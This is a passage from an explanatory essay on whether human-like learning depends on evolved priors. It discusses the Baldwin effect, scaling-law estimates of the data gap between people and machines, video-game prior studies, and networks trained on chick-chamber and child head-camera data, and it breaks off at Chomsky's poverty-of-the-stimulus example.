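Adam Marblestone runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. He argues in a December 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that machine learning has neglected the variety of things a brain might be training itself to do. Engineers tend to choose simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next piece of text. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many loss functions for different brain areas, and that they switch on at different stages of development, so that together they work like a curriculum. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, adds that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a genome would have plenty of room for a thousand of them.

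One difficulty is that people want things that didn't exist when their genes evolved. Someone can be embarrassed about making a mistake on a podcast, although podcasts are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. Marblestone borrows his answer from Byrnes's theory, in which a mostly innate part of the brain trains the parts that learn.

Suppose an innate circuit makes a person flinch whenever something small and dark moves quickly towards them. The circuit contains no concept of a spider, but part of the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the cortex just before. Once the person has learned what spiders are, the sentence "there's a spider on your back" can trigger the same prediction and make them afraid. The genome only had to specify a crude detector and a way of learning to predict its output. Learning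 in the cortex extends the fear to situations the detector could never recognise.

Marblestone cites recent atlases of cell types in the mouse brain as evidence. The regions that produce innate responses have many more unusual and specialised types of neuron than the cortex. He would expect this if evolution had to wire those regions precisely, because neurons that must connect correctly without learning need distinctive molecules to recognise one another. But these regions also control many bodily functions and reflexes, so they might need many cell types even if their rewards contributed little to intelligence. Marblestone couldn't say how much of the genome goes into wiring them, and he describes his view about loss functions as a "personal hunch".

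If he is right, human learning depends on a strong but fairly short evolved prior, and engineers might be able to write down an equivalent or search for one.

### How learning helps evolution find a prior

Evolution and learning can also help each other. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this with a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can make its connection present, make it absent, or leave it undecided. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible arrangements is useful, and an arrangement with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none.

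Each organism then gets up to 1,000 learning trials. In each trial it sets its undecided connections at random, and it stops if it finds the useful arrangement. Organisms that succeed sooner tend to have more offspring. The offspring inherit only the original genes, with the undecided ones still undecided, so nothing a parent learned enters the genome.

An organism with twelve correct genes and eight undecided ones has $2^8 = 256$ ways to set the eight connections, so 1,000 random trials will find the right setting about 98% of the time. An organism that couldn't learn would gain nothing from the same twelve correct genes unless its other eight were also right. As Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning*, learning makes a partial set of correct genes valuable. Selection can then improve the genome one gene at a time. It also removes wrong genes, because a single one makes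 success impossible, however many trials the organism gets.

The simulated population found the solution after producing far fewer than a million organisms, but it never found it without learning. Even if an organism without learning had all 20 genes right by chance, its offspring would probably have lost the combination when it mated with a different organism. This interaction between learning and evolution is known as the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

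Selection did very little to fix the last few undecided genes. With only two left there are four possible settings, and an organism will usually find the right one within a few trials. So a species may go on learning something in every generation, even though the answer never changes, because learning it is quick. The genome doesn't have to specify everything an animal reliably ends up with.

Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic. In their simulation, only a complete solution helps an organism at all. The Baldwin effect matters much less if evolution can usually improve animals in small steps without help from learning. The simulated learning is also very crude, and Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, describe it as random search rather than real learning. Hinton and Nowlan had already argued that a better learning method would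 make the effect stronger.

They also point out that an organism can benefit from learning only if it can tell when it has succeeded, so some way of recognising success must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. This fits Marblestone's emphasis on rewards quite well, because a species could evolve an inherited goal first and inherited ways of reaching it later. Some abilities that are innate today may have started out as goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach.

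### Inheriting the ability to learn

Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary neural networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They briefly trained each network in a generation by gradient descent, then scored it. They bred the next generation from the best three by making small random changes to the weights those networks had before training. As in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, what the parents learned affected how many offspring they had but wasn't passed on.

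In one task, the networks had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. A network that hadn't evolved needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while one that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Before this training, the evolved networks were no better at the task, and by some measurements they were worse. By contrast, the networks that Shuvaev and colleagues grew from a small genome started with considerable skill but learned no faster than usual. A network can therefore inherit skill and a readiness to learn separately, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

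*eLife*'s editors called the study useful but its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that went through repeated short training and random changes without selection, to show how much of the improvement selection caused. Another pointed out that earlier researchers had published very similar algorithms. Each offspring in this model also inherits a complete set of weights, so the model has no genomic bottleneck.

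Midler and Vazquez's networks also faced the same task in every generation, so their tenfold speed-up may show only that evolution can prepare a network to learn these particular facts about plants and animals. One reviewer suggested evolving the networks on a range of tasks and then testing how quickly they learn a particular one. If that task were new to them, the experiment would be a much better test of whether selection can produce a general learner.

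## Do evolved priors explain why people learn from less data?

Premise 3 of the argument from evolution is that general intelligence depends on strong priors of the kind evolution supplied. The usual evidence is that people need far less data than machines to learn almost anything. Evolved priors could explain this, but so could what people see and hear besides language, what they have already learned, the teaching they get, the size of their brains, or a better learning rule.

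### How large is the gap?

In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads, usually a word or part of one.) He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

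DeepMind's AlphaStar became a top-level player of the strategy game StarCraft II after imitating about 18 years' worth of human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. A person can become competitive in well under a year. This comparison comes from a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, which argues that most of the gap between how much data people and machines need disappears on closer inspection.

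The most popular comparison is with driving. Patel says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. He thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's previous sixteen years. Those years contain about 90,000 waking hours. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 75 times the teenager's waking life for Waymo and 3,700 times for Tesla. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla but not Waymo's road driving, although Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. These totals also don't show the least data a self-driving car would need, because the companies have good reason to keep collecting more.

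Patel also argues that the gap persists after a model has finished its general training. An experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each new skill. The LessWrong post replies that a leading model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. These are different kinds of learning, because the experts' examples change the model's weights, while the single example helps only as long as it remains in the text the model is reading.

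### Counting what the eyes take in

A count of words leaves out most of what a child perceives. In 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have already sent the brain over fifty times as much data as the text in a large language model's training set. The LessWrong post corrects several of his assumptions. It relies on a 2006 study by Koch and colleagues, who measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second through its million or so nerve fibres. That is an eighth of LeCun's rate per fibre. The post then adds only 20% for the second eye, since both eyes see nearly the same scene, and allows 200 million waking seconds up to the age of 12:

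$$10^7 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits} \approx 300\ \text{terabytes}$$

The largest text collections that developers of open models have reported contain about 40 trillion tokens, which take up 80 terabytes at two bytes per token. Much of the text is predictable, so each token carries only about 4 bits of information, which brings the total down to 20 terabytes. A 12-year-old's eyes have therefore supplied about 4 times as much data as the text by the first count and about 15 times as much by the second.

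Patel considers this objection too, but he puts a person's total sensory input by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, the retinal estimate comes to 600 trillion tokens by the age of 12, over a thousand times more. Patel doesn't explain how he converts sight into tokens, and there may be no good way to. A child who stares at a bedroom wall receives many bits and learns almost nothing from them. The LessWrong post notes that its figure doesn't subtract this kind of repetition.

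People who are blind or deaf from birth provide a better test of whether sensory data matters. Patel argues that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so billions of tokens of sight or sound can't be what makes people smart. Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong post, makes the same point about blind and deafblind people. He believes, from memory, that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If he is right, a 12-year-old who has never seen anything has received about 3 terabytes, well below the 20 terabytes in the text collection. According to the post, however, the other senses might double the total, in which case blindness would only halve it.

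Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites a study of intelligence in blind or deaf people, but their general point seems right. It doesn't show that people need no sensory experience, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves things. Patel also claims that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This claim is weaker, because sign languages are complete languages, so signed conversation should count too, and he doesn't estimate how much of it there is. Byrnes also points out that leading models train on pictures as well as text, so anyone who adds vision to the human side of the comparison should add it to the machine's side too.

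### Eighteen years of preparation for a driving lesson

The LessWrong post argues that people can learn to drive in thirty hours because they are adjusting abilities they have spent nearly two decades acquiring, much as engineers adapt a pretrained model to a new task. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what a pedestrian is as well as how to avoid one.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare thirty hours with everything Waymo has collected. He proposes instead giving a general learning algorithm eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then thirty hours of driving practice. He argues that no existing algorithm would learn to drive competently this way. If one could, he thinks, companies would already have used it, because this would have been far easier than what they did. The post's author thinks there is about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged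 version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run this experiment, so the estimate is a guess, and two years of driving is still several hundred times more than thirty hours.

Earlier learning therefore accounts for some of the gap in driving, but that learning was itself very quick. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever recalls being very excited about cars at five, and is fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive. A five-year-old is mostly at home and sees little variety, so he accepts that an evolved prior for vision may have helped.

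Another reason self-driving companies need so much data, according to the post, is that the network has to fit inside the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the driver's brain is over a thousand times larger. The difference in size might matter a good deal, because larger networks generally need less data.

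### Could people learn faster because their brains are so large?

Patel assumes that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, so a person's network would be twenty times larger. Researchers have measured how model size and data affect performance, which makes it possible to estimate how much data the extra size could save. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described each model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by the formula

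$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is a penalty for limited size and the third is a penalty for limited training data.

Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. A model is compute-optimal if it splits the budget in the way that gives the lowest loss. At that point, making the model 1% larger and its data 1% smaller should leave the loss almost unchanged, which requires

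$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size penalty is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty, and the two add up to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. Now suppose the model has unlimited parameters and only $D'$ tokens. The size penalty vanishes, so the loss stays the same if

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

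With the 2022 constants, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$, this is about 8.5. Enlarging a compute-optimal model could never reduce the data it needs by more than that factor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published graph and found that the 2022 fit was poor, mostly because the constants were rounded and the fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of about 7.1. With twenty times as many parameters rather than infinitely many, the factor falls to about 4. Even unlimited size would only narrow a 50,000-fold gap to about 6,000- or 7,000-fold.

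The calculation assumes that the model was compute-optimal. Companies often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run, and increasing the size of such a model would reduce the data it needs by more. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model could in principle match the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens using about 165 times less data. That is much more than the factor of 8.5, but it still leaves most of the gap.

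Some of the gap also reflects how companies choose to train. According to the LessWrong post, repeating text up to four times in training helps a model almost as much as the same amount of new text would. Companies usually prefer new text because it has been plentiful, so current training practices don't show how little data these networks could learn from.

The formula itself isn't beyond dispute. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on such laws, found that choices about the form of the equation and the fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) did confirm the original advice on how to divide a budget between size and data. But Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula is least accurate when a model is very large for its data or very small for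 it, and an infinitely large model is the extreme case. They propose

$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

in which size and data interact. Two models still have equal losses only if the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the factor is again $(1+\beta/\alpha)^{1/\beta}$. The constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to two large sets of training runs give 7.7 for one and 2.7 for the other.

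Applying any of this to brains is much riskier. If each synapse counts as one parameter, a brain with a hundred trillion synapses is over 6,000 times the size of the largest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, and nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. In one study that the LessWrong post cites, a network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron, though much of what a neuron does may be of no use to the brain's computations. More fundamentally, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how transformers improve as they learn from text by gradient descent. A learner with different priors or a different learning rule could have quite different constants. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". If so, making today's models bigger won't be enough to make them learn as people do, but his conclusion leaves open whether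 the difference comes from priors or the learning rule.

### A video game without the clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a simple game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, using ladders and platforms and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then changed how the game looked or responded, but kept its underlying layout and the shortest route to the door the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

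| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 |
| Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
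| As with the textures, but every platform and ladder also looks different | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many decoy blocks of different colours | 7.7 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. With all the visual clues hidden, players died about 40 times on average and wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from \$1 to \$2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates how hard that version was if it covers only the players who finished.

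The full game was too difficult for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. The program used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), with an added incentive to explore unfamiliar situations. It needed about 4 million actions. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference. But the program needed nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, into which engineers had built the prior that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

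People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, so the program needed roughly 1,300 times as many. When the researchers disguised the objects and surfaces, people needed about 6,500 actions, and the gap fell to about 600 times. If hiding all the visual clues slowed people elevenfold in the smaller game, as it did in the full one, the program would still need over a hundred times as many actions. Such clues explain a good part of the gap in these games but not all of it. The researchers also hadn't removed all of the players' prior knowledge. Players still knew that things fall, what the arrow keys do, and that games have goals.

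The study shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but it doesn't separate evolved priors from learned ones. Players must have learned that keys open doors, and they may also have learned from other games that progress usually means moving up and to the right. The more general assumptions, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar things behave similarly, are better candidates for evolved priors. Dubey and colleagues note that the assumptions that mattered most to players are also the ones infants show earliest. For example, babies treat objects as connected wholes by about two months, but take until 18 to 24 months to recognise particular objects quickly and accurately. This is consistent with evolved priors, but a two-month-old has also had two months to learn, and babies may learn first what they find useful most often.

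Strong expectations can also make people worse at a game. In another test, a robot and a princess appeared on the screen, with rewards hidden in the empty space. All thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming

Sutskever offers a way to separate the two sources of knowledge in his interview with Patel, which is to look at skills that evolution can't have prepared anyone for. His argument has roughly four steps:

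1. If people learn a skill quickly and reliably, and it was useful to their ancestors for many millions of years, an evolved prior for that skill may be the reason.
2. People also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably.
3. These hardly existed until recently, so evolution can't have supplied a prior for them.
4. The reason people learn well is therefore probably something more fundamental than a complicated prior, namely a better way of learning.

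Sutskever calls this an indication, not a proof. He agreed with Patel's remark that models are already better than the average person at mathematics and coding but that people still seem better at *learning*. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. Step 2 seems right for his comparison of people with models. People may not learn mathematics very quickly, since schools spend over a decade teaching it and many pupils never get far, but those years contain very little text by the standards of a language model.

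The step from 3 to 4 is weaker. Evolution had no time to produce a prior for algebra, but algebra may use abilities that evolved for something else. Newborns seem to have a rough sense of number, and rats inherit a tendency to form maps of space. Programmers also use language and keep track of goals, causes and the order of events. If mathematics and programming draw mainly on older abilities like these, evolved priors could explain why people learn them quickly, even though none of those priors evolved for mathematics. It is hard to say how much this explains, because following a proof takes much more than the rough sense of number that lets an infant see that sixteen dots are more than eight.

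Culture may also help people learn from less data. People invented mathematical notation and programming languages and kept the ones that others could learn, so these very likely suit human brains. Teachers also choose examples, explain mistakes and put topics in a sensible order. This can't be the whole explanation, because language models learn from the same textbooks and programming languages. The LessWrong post also expresses doubt that a careful order matters much, since adults tend to become fluent in a language faster through immersion than in a classroom, and training small language models on material ordered by difficulty has brought little improvement. But a pupil can ask a teacher about the exact step that went wrong, which a model in pretraining can't do.

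The remaining reply is that a better learning algorithm must itself have evolved. Sutskever could accept this, and elsewhere in the interview he gives evolution a fairly large role. He describes a man who lost all emotion through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suspects that evolution hard-coded part of people's value function, their running sense of whether things are going well or badly. He says learner drivers use this sense to correct themselves without waiting for a teacher's feedback. If he is right about driving, the better learning algorithm includes inherited feelings, much as Marblestone would expect.

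The LessWrong post suggests that the rest of the algorithm may be model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the consequences of its actions and then practises on imagined ones. The post argues that the brain is unlikely to have a better way of adjusting its connections than gradient descent, since the more biologically realistic methods researchers have tried don't match it on large tasks. EfficientZero V2, which uses model-based reinforcement learning, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. In *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore, it scored about 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

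These results suggest that better algorithms can let machines learn from far less real experience without any evolved knowledge, but that in some games prior knowledge about where to look matters more. Byrnes would also count imagined practice as data when comparing machines with people, because someone rehearsing a chess game in his head isn't taking in much else. He thinks the brain uses a kind of model-based learning that nobody has yet discovered.

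### An evolved readiness to follow instructions

In *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, Kumar (2026) argues that natural selection gave people a bias towards treating what others tell them as a guide to action, because groups that could pass on skills this way had an advantage. This prior would help people learn mathematics and programming, even though both are recent in evolutionary terms. Adults can often do an unfamiliar task correctly on their first attempt after reading or hearing how.

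A bias like this could greatly reduce the data a learner needs. In the spam example there were 256 possible policies for eight kinds of message, and a learner that treats all the policies alike needs to see all eight kinds before it can be sure which policy is right. The sentence "reject mail that has exactly one of 'click' and red text" specifies a single policy. The teacher may have needed a lot of experience to find the rule, but the pupil doesn't have to repeat that experience.

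Kumar's evidence comes from earlier studies of people and other animals. Macaques often need many practice trials to learn even simple links between a signal and a response, while people can be highly accurate on the first trial if someone explains the rule. A bonobo named Kanzi could carry out dozens of simple spoken commands, such as "Put your ball on the pine needles", but only about as well as a toddler. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children copied every action an adult performed, including the pointless ones, while chimpanzees skipped the pointless ones. Dogs can use human pointing to choose the right object, while chimpanzees often do no better than chance. Dog pups also do better on this test than wolf pups of a similar age.

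The comparison of dogs with wolves shows most clearly that selection can produce a readiness to follow human signals, because the wolves had also grown up with people. The evidence for humans is much less direct. The adults in these experiments had been following instructions since early childhood, and nobody could explain the rule to a macaque, which has no language. Children may copy pointless actions because they have learned that adults usually have a reason for what they do, though Kumar notes that researchers have found this copying in many cultures.

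*Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* is a position paper with no new experiments, but it makes predictions. Kumar predicts that briefly disrupting the side of the prefrontal cortex while someone receives instructions should make it harder for them to set up a new task without affecting familiar ones. Toddlers should also be able to follow instructions for new tasks at an early age, and Kumar suggests tracking whether they improve as their language does. Neither result would show that the bias toward following instructions evolved. A brain region can become important for a skill through practice, and a child who learned to follow instructions would presumably get better at it as her language improved.

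Language models can acquire this bias by learning. The original GPT-3 could continue a text or imitate a few examples, but it couldn't reliably do what a user asked. Engineers fixed this with instruction tuning, which is further training on many pairs of instructions and good responses. The models then followed instructions for tasks that weren't among the examples. Kumar compares this training to what evolution did for people. If the comparison is right, machines already learn from data to follow instructions, a prior that matters a great deal for general intelligence.

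## What does a machine learn from a newborn's or a child's experience?

People and machines usually learn from very different data, so the most direct test of premise 3 is to train a network with random starting weights on roughly what a chick or a child experienced. If the network acquires the same ability, then that ability doesn't require inherited knowledge of the subject, only whatever priors the network has, though the chick or child may still have inherited such knowledge. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network could lack an innate representation, a better learning rule, or some part of the experience that the researchers didn't reproduce.

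### Raising a network in a chick's chamber

For vision, the psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University have probably come closest to this test. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from Wood's earlier results with 35 chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in white chambers with a screen at each end. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rotated back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object and stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other an unfamiliar one, from the familiar range of angles or one of eleven new ranges. The chicks recognised their own object from new angles, even when the new angle changed the image more than swapping the objects would have.

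The researchers then built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a simulated chick around it, with a camera on its head. They trained networks on the resulting pictures without labels. One was a vision transformer, which receives each picture as 64 square patches and, unlike a convolutional network, has to learn which parts of a picture are related. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, give the transformer's loss function for the picture at time $t$:

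$$\text{loss}_t = -\ln \frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+1})/\tau} + e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{s(z_t,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the network's representation of the picture, $s$ measures how similar two representations are, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.5. The pictures are a tenth of a second apart. Suppose a batch contains the current picture and ten others, including the next two. If the network represents all ten as equally similar to the current one, the loss is about 1.61. If it gives the next two a similarity of 1 and the other eight a similarity of 0, the loss falls to about 0.43. Training therefore pushes the network to represent successive views similarly.

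After training on 80,000 pictures, the transformers matched or exceeded the chicks' performance. All but the smallest also tended to do well or badly at the same angles as the chicks. If a chick's visual system takes in ten pictures a second and the chick sleeps half the time, 80,000 pictures amount to about four hours of its life. But each transformer went through the pictures 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, while a chick takes in about 3 million pictures in its first week.

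Wood originally concluded from the chicks' success that machinery for recognising objects was "an inherent feature of the newborn brain". He and his colleagues now make that claim only about a general ability to learn from how views change over time.

### How much was still built in?

The loss function is based on the assumption that what an animal sees now and a fifth of a second later usually belong together. This is a prior about the world, though a much more general one than the representation of solid objects that Spelke attributes to infants. The researchers also programmed the simulated chick to keep the object in the centre of its view as it crossed the chamber. Real chicks stay near the object because of an innate tendency to imprint, so the training data already included part of what evolution supplies.

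A convolutional network needs even less from experience. Pandey and colleagues found that a 34-layer network scored 76% before any training on the chamber pictures, where guessing would give 50%. A ten-layer network started at 60% and reached 89% after training. Evolution could similarly have given a chick some of its ability through the general layout of its visual system, without any knowledge of particular objects.

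All these scores depend on a simple classifier that the researchers fitted to the network's representations after training, using labelled pictures of both objects. The chicks never got labels, and they had seen only one object before the tests began. In a stricter version, the researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object alone, and it made larger errors on the unfamiliar object for three of the four sizes of transformer. But the reported statistics suggest a difference of only about 0.2 standard deviations, so comparing the errors on a single pair of pictures would identify the familiar object about 55% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the chicks' performance, because a chick can watch the two screens for twenty minutes before its choice counts, but the stricter test supports a weaker conclusion than the headline result.

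### Priors in the eye

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested whether networks group new objects by shape or by colour, using every combination of four shapes and four colours. Chicks group by shape even when raised with a single object. Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour, but after training in a simulated chamber, all but the smallest grouped them by shape. The transformers mostly failed, or learned only partly, if the pictures came in random order, if the simulated chick kept its head still, or if it jumped from place to place. A convolutional network with the same loss function needed less variety and failed only when the pictures were out of order. Its built-in assumptions about images made up for missing experience, as one would expect from the theory of priors.

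But during the transformers' training, a program randomly cropped, flipped and blurred the pictures, changed their colours or turned them grey. When the researchers tried these alterations one at a time on video from adults' head cameras, only the two that affected colour led the networks to group by shape. Without any alterations, the networks kept grouping by colour. Training a network to represent a red cup and a grey cup alike more or less trains it to ignore colour, so the colour alterations come close to building in the grouping by shape.

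Pandey and colleagues reply that the eye does something similar. About 95% of the light-sensitive cells in a human retina are rods, which don't distinguish colours, and the cones, which do, are densest in the centre. When they replaced the artificial alterations with a filter that kept colour only in a small central area, the networks learned shape again. Natural selection may therefore have contributed to a preference for shape through the eye. However, they tested the filter on video from human adults. Chickens have more cones than rods and very good colour vision, so a human-like retina can't explain how chicks learn shape.

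Visual systems also receive input before birth or hatching, from bursts of activity that spread across the retina. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 pictures of simulated retinal waves, using simulation settings based on recordings from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to the orientation of lines and the later layers to shape, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the picture. Newborn visual systems also have these three features, which the untrained networks lacked. These measures describe a network's organisation and don't test how well it would recognise an object.

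Genes build the retina that produces the waves, although the researchers present their findings as evidence for learning over genetic instruction. Natural selection could supply a prior through a body that generates suitable training data, which would need far less genetic information than encoding a wiring diagram. A sensitivity to edges that developed this way would still be innate in the sense used here, because the animal would never have seen an edge.

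### Where the networks fall short of chicks

An animal also has to work out where an object ends and its background begins. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024), chicks that had grown up with one object on one background still recognised it on new backgrounds and from new angles. The simulated chicks in this study could choose their own movements and learned by reinforcement, with a reward for keeping the familiar object large in their field of view. They learned to approach the object, but none solved the task, because the background strongly affected what they recognised. The simplest ones performed at chance when both the familiar and the unfamiliar object were on new backgrounds.

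The object and its background always appeared together, so a learner that only tracks what occurs together had no reason to separate them. But the object rotated in front of a background picture, so a learner could have separated them if it expected things that move together to belong together. Chicks may inherit that expectation or learn it very quickly, and the experiment doesn't show which. It also used different learning programs from the transformers that had succeeded with a time-based loss function.

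More direct evidence for innate knowledge comes from chicks reared in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another. They still succeeded at tests of object permanence, the ability to represent an object that has gone out of sight. They can't have learned this by watching objects disappear behind one another and come back, though they could have learned something from looking away from an object and back.

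Chicks also fail in ways that would be surprising if they hatched fully able to recognise objects. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that they recognised virtual objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. According to Pandey and colleagues, transformers trained in the same environments as chicks show the same successes and failures, while convolutional networks do not. If transformers and chicks also succeed and fail alike on many more tasks, that will be better evidence that they learn in similar ways than a similar average score would be.

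### Training on a child's head camera

Researchers who study human infants use head cameras, because they can't raise a child in a chamber. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one young child's camera. On visual recognition tests, the best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Networks trained to complete partly hidden pictures could fill in an object's rough outline and colour but did poorly on finer details.

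Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues added language in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used transcripts of what people said and 61 hours of video from the same child, about 1% of the child's waking life between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their network learned to give similar representations to a video frame and the words spoken at the time. In the main test, it was given a word like "ball" and had to pick the matching picture from four frames of the child's own video. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On clean photographs of unfamiliar objects, it was right about 35% of the time.

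A network can learn the meanings of some common nouns from what a single child saw and heard, without any inherited assumptions about word meanings. But its training relied on the assumption that words usually relate to what is in view, and the transcripts had already divided speech into words, which a baby has to do for herself. The image network was convolutional and had already been trained on the child's video using artificially altered frames. The head camera also recorded whatever the child turned towards. If innate drives lead babies to look at faces and reach for toys, the video will contain many faces and toys, and the network benefits from those drives without having them. The network also had disadvantages, since it couldn't touch anything, ask for a name or move to get a better view.

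Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, later found units in Vong and colleagues' network that recognise objects whose names it had never learned. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language models*, analysed a larger collection of head-camera video. They found that ideal moments for learning a word, such as someone saying "look at the ball" while a ball is in view, are much rarer for children than in the captioned pictures usually used to train models. Children presumably learn nouns from fewer clean examples than the usual training methods rely on, perhaps because of innate assumptions, or because they can follow a parent's gaze and remember what happened a minute ago.

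### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for innate knowledge of language comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. The usual example is the English yes-or-no question. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a child could follow either of two rules:

- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

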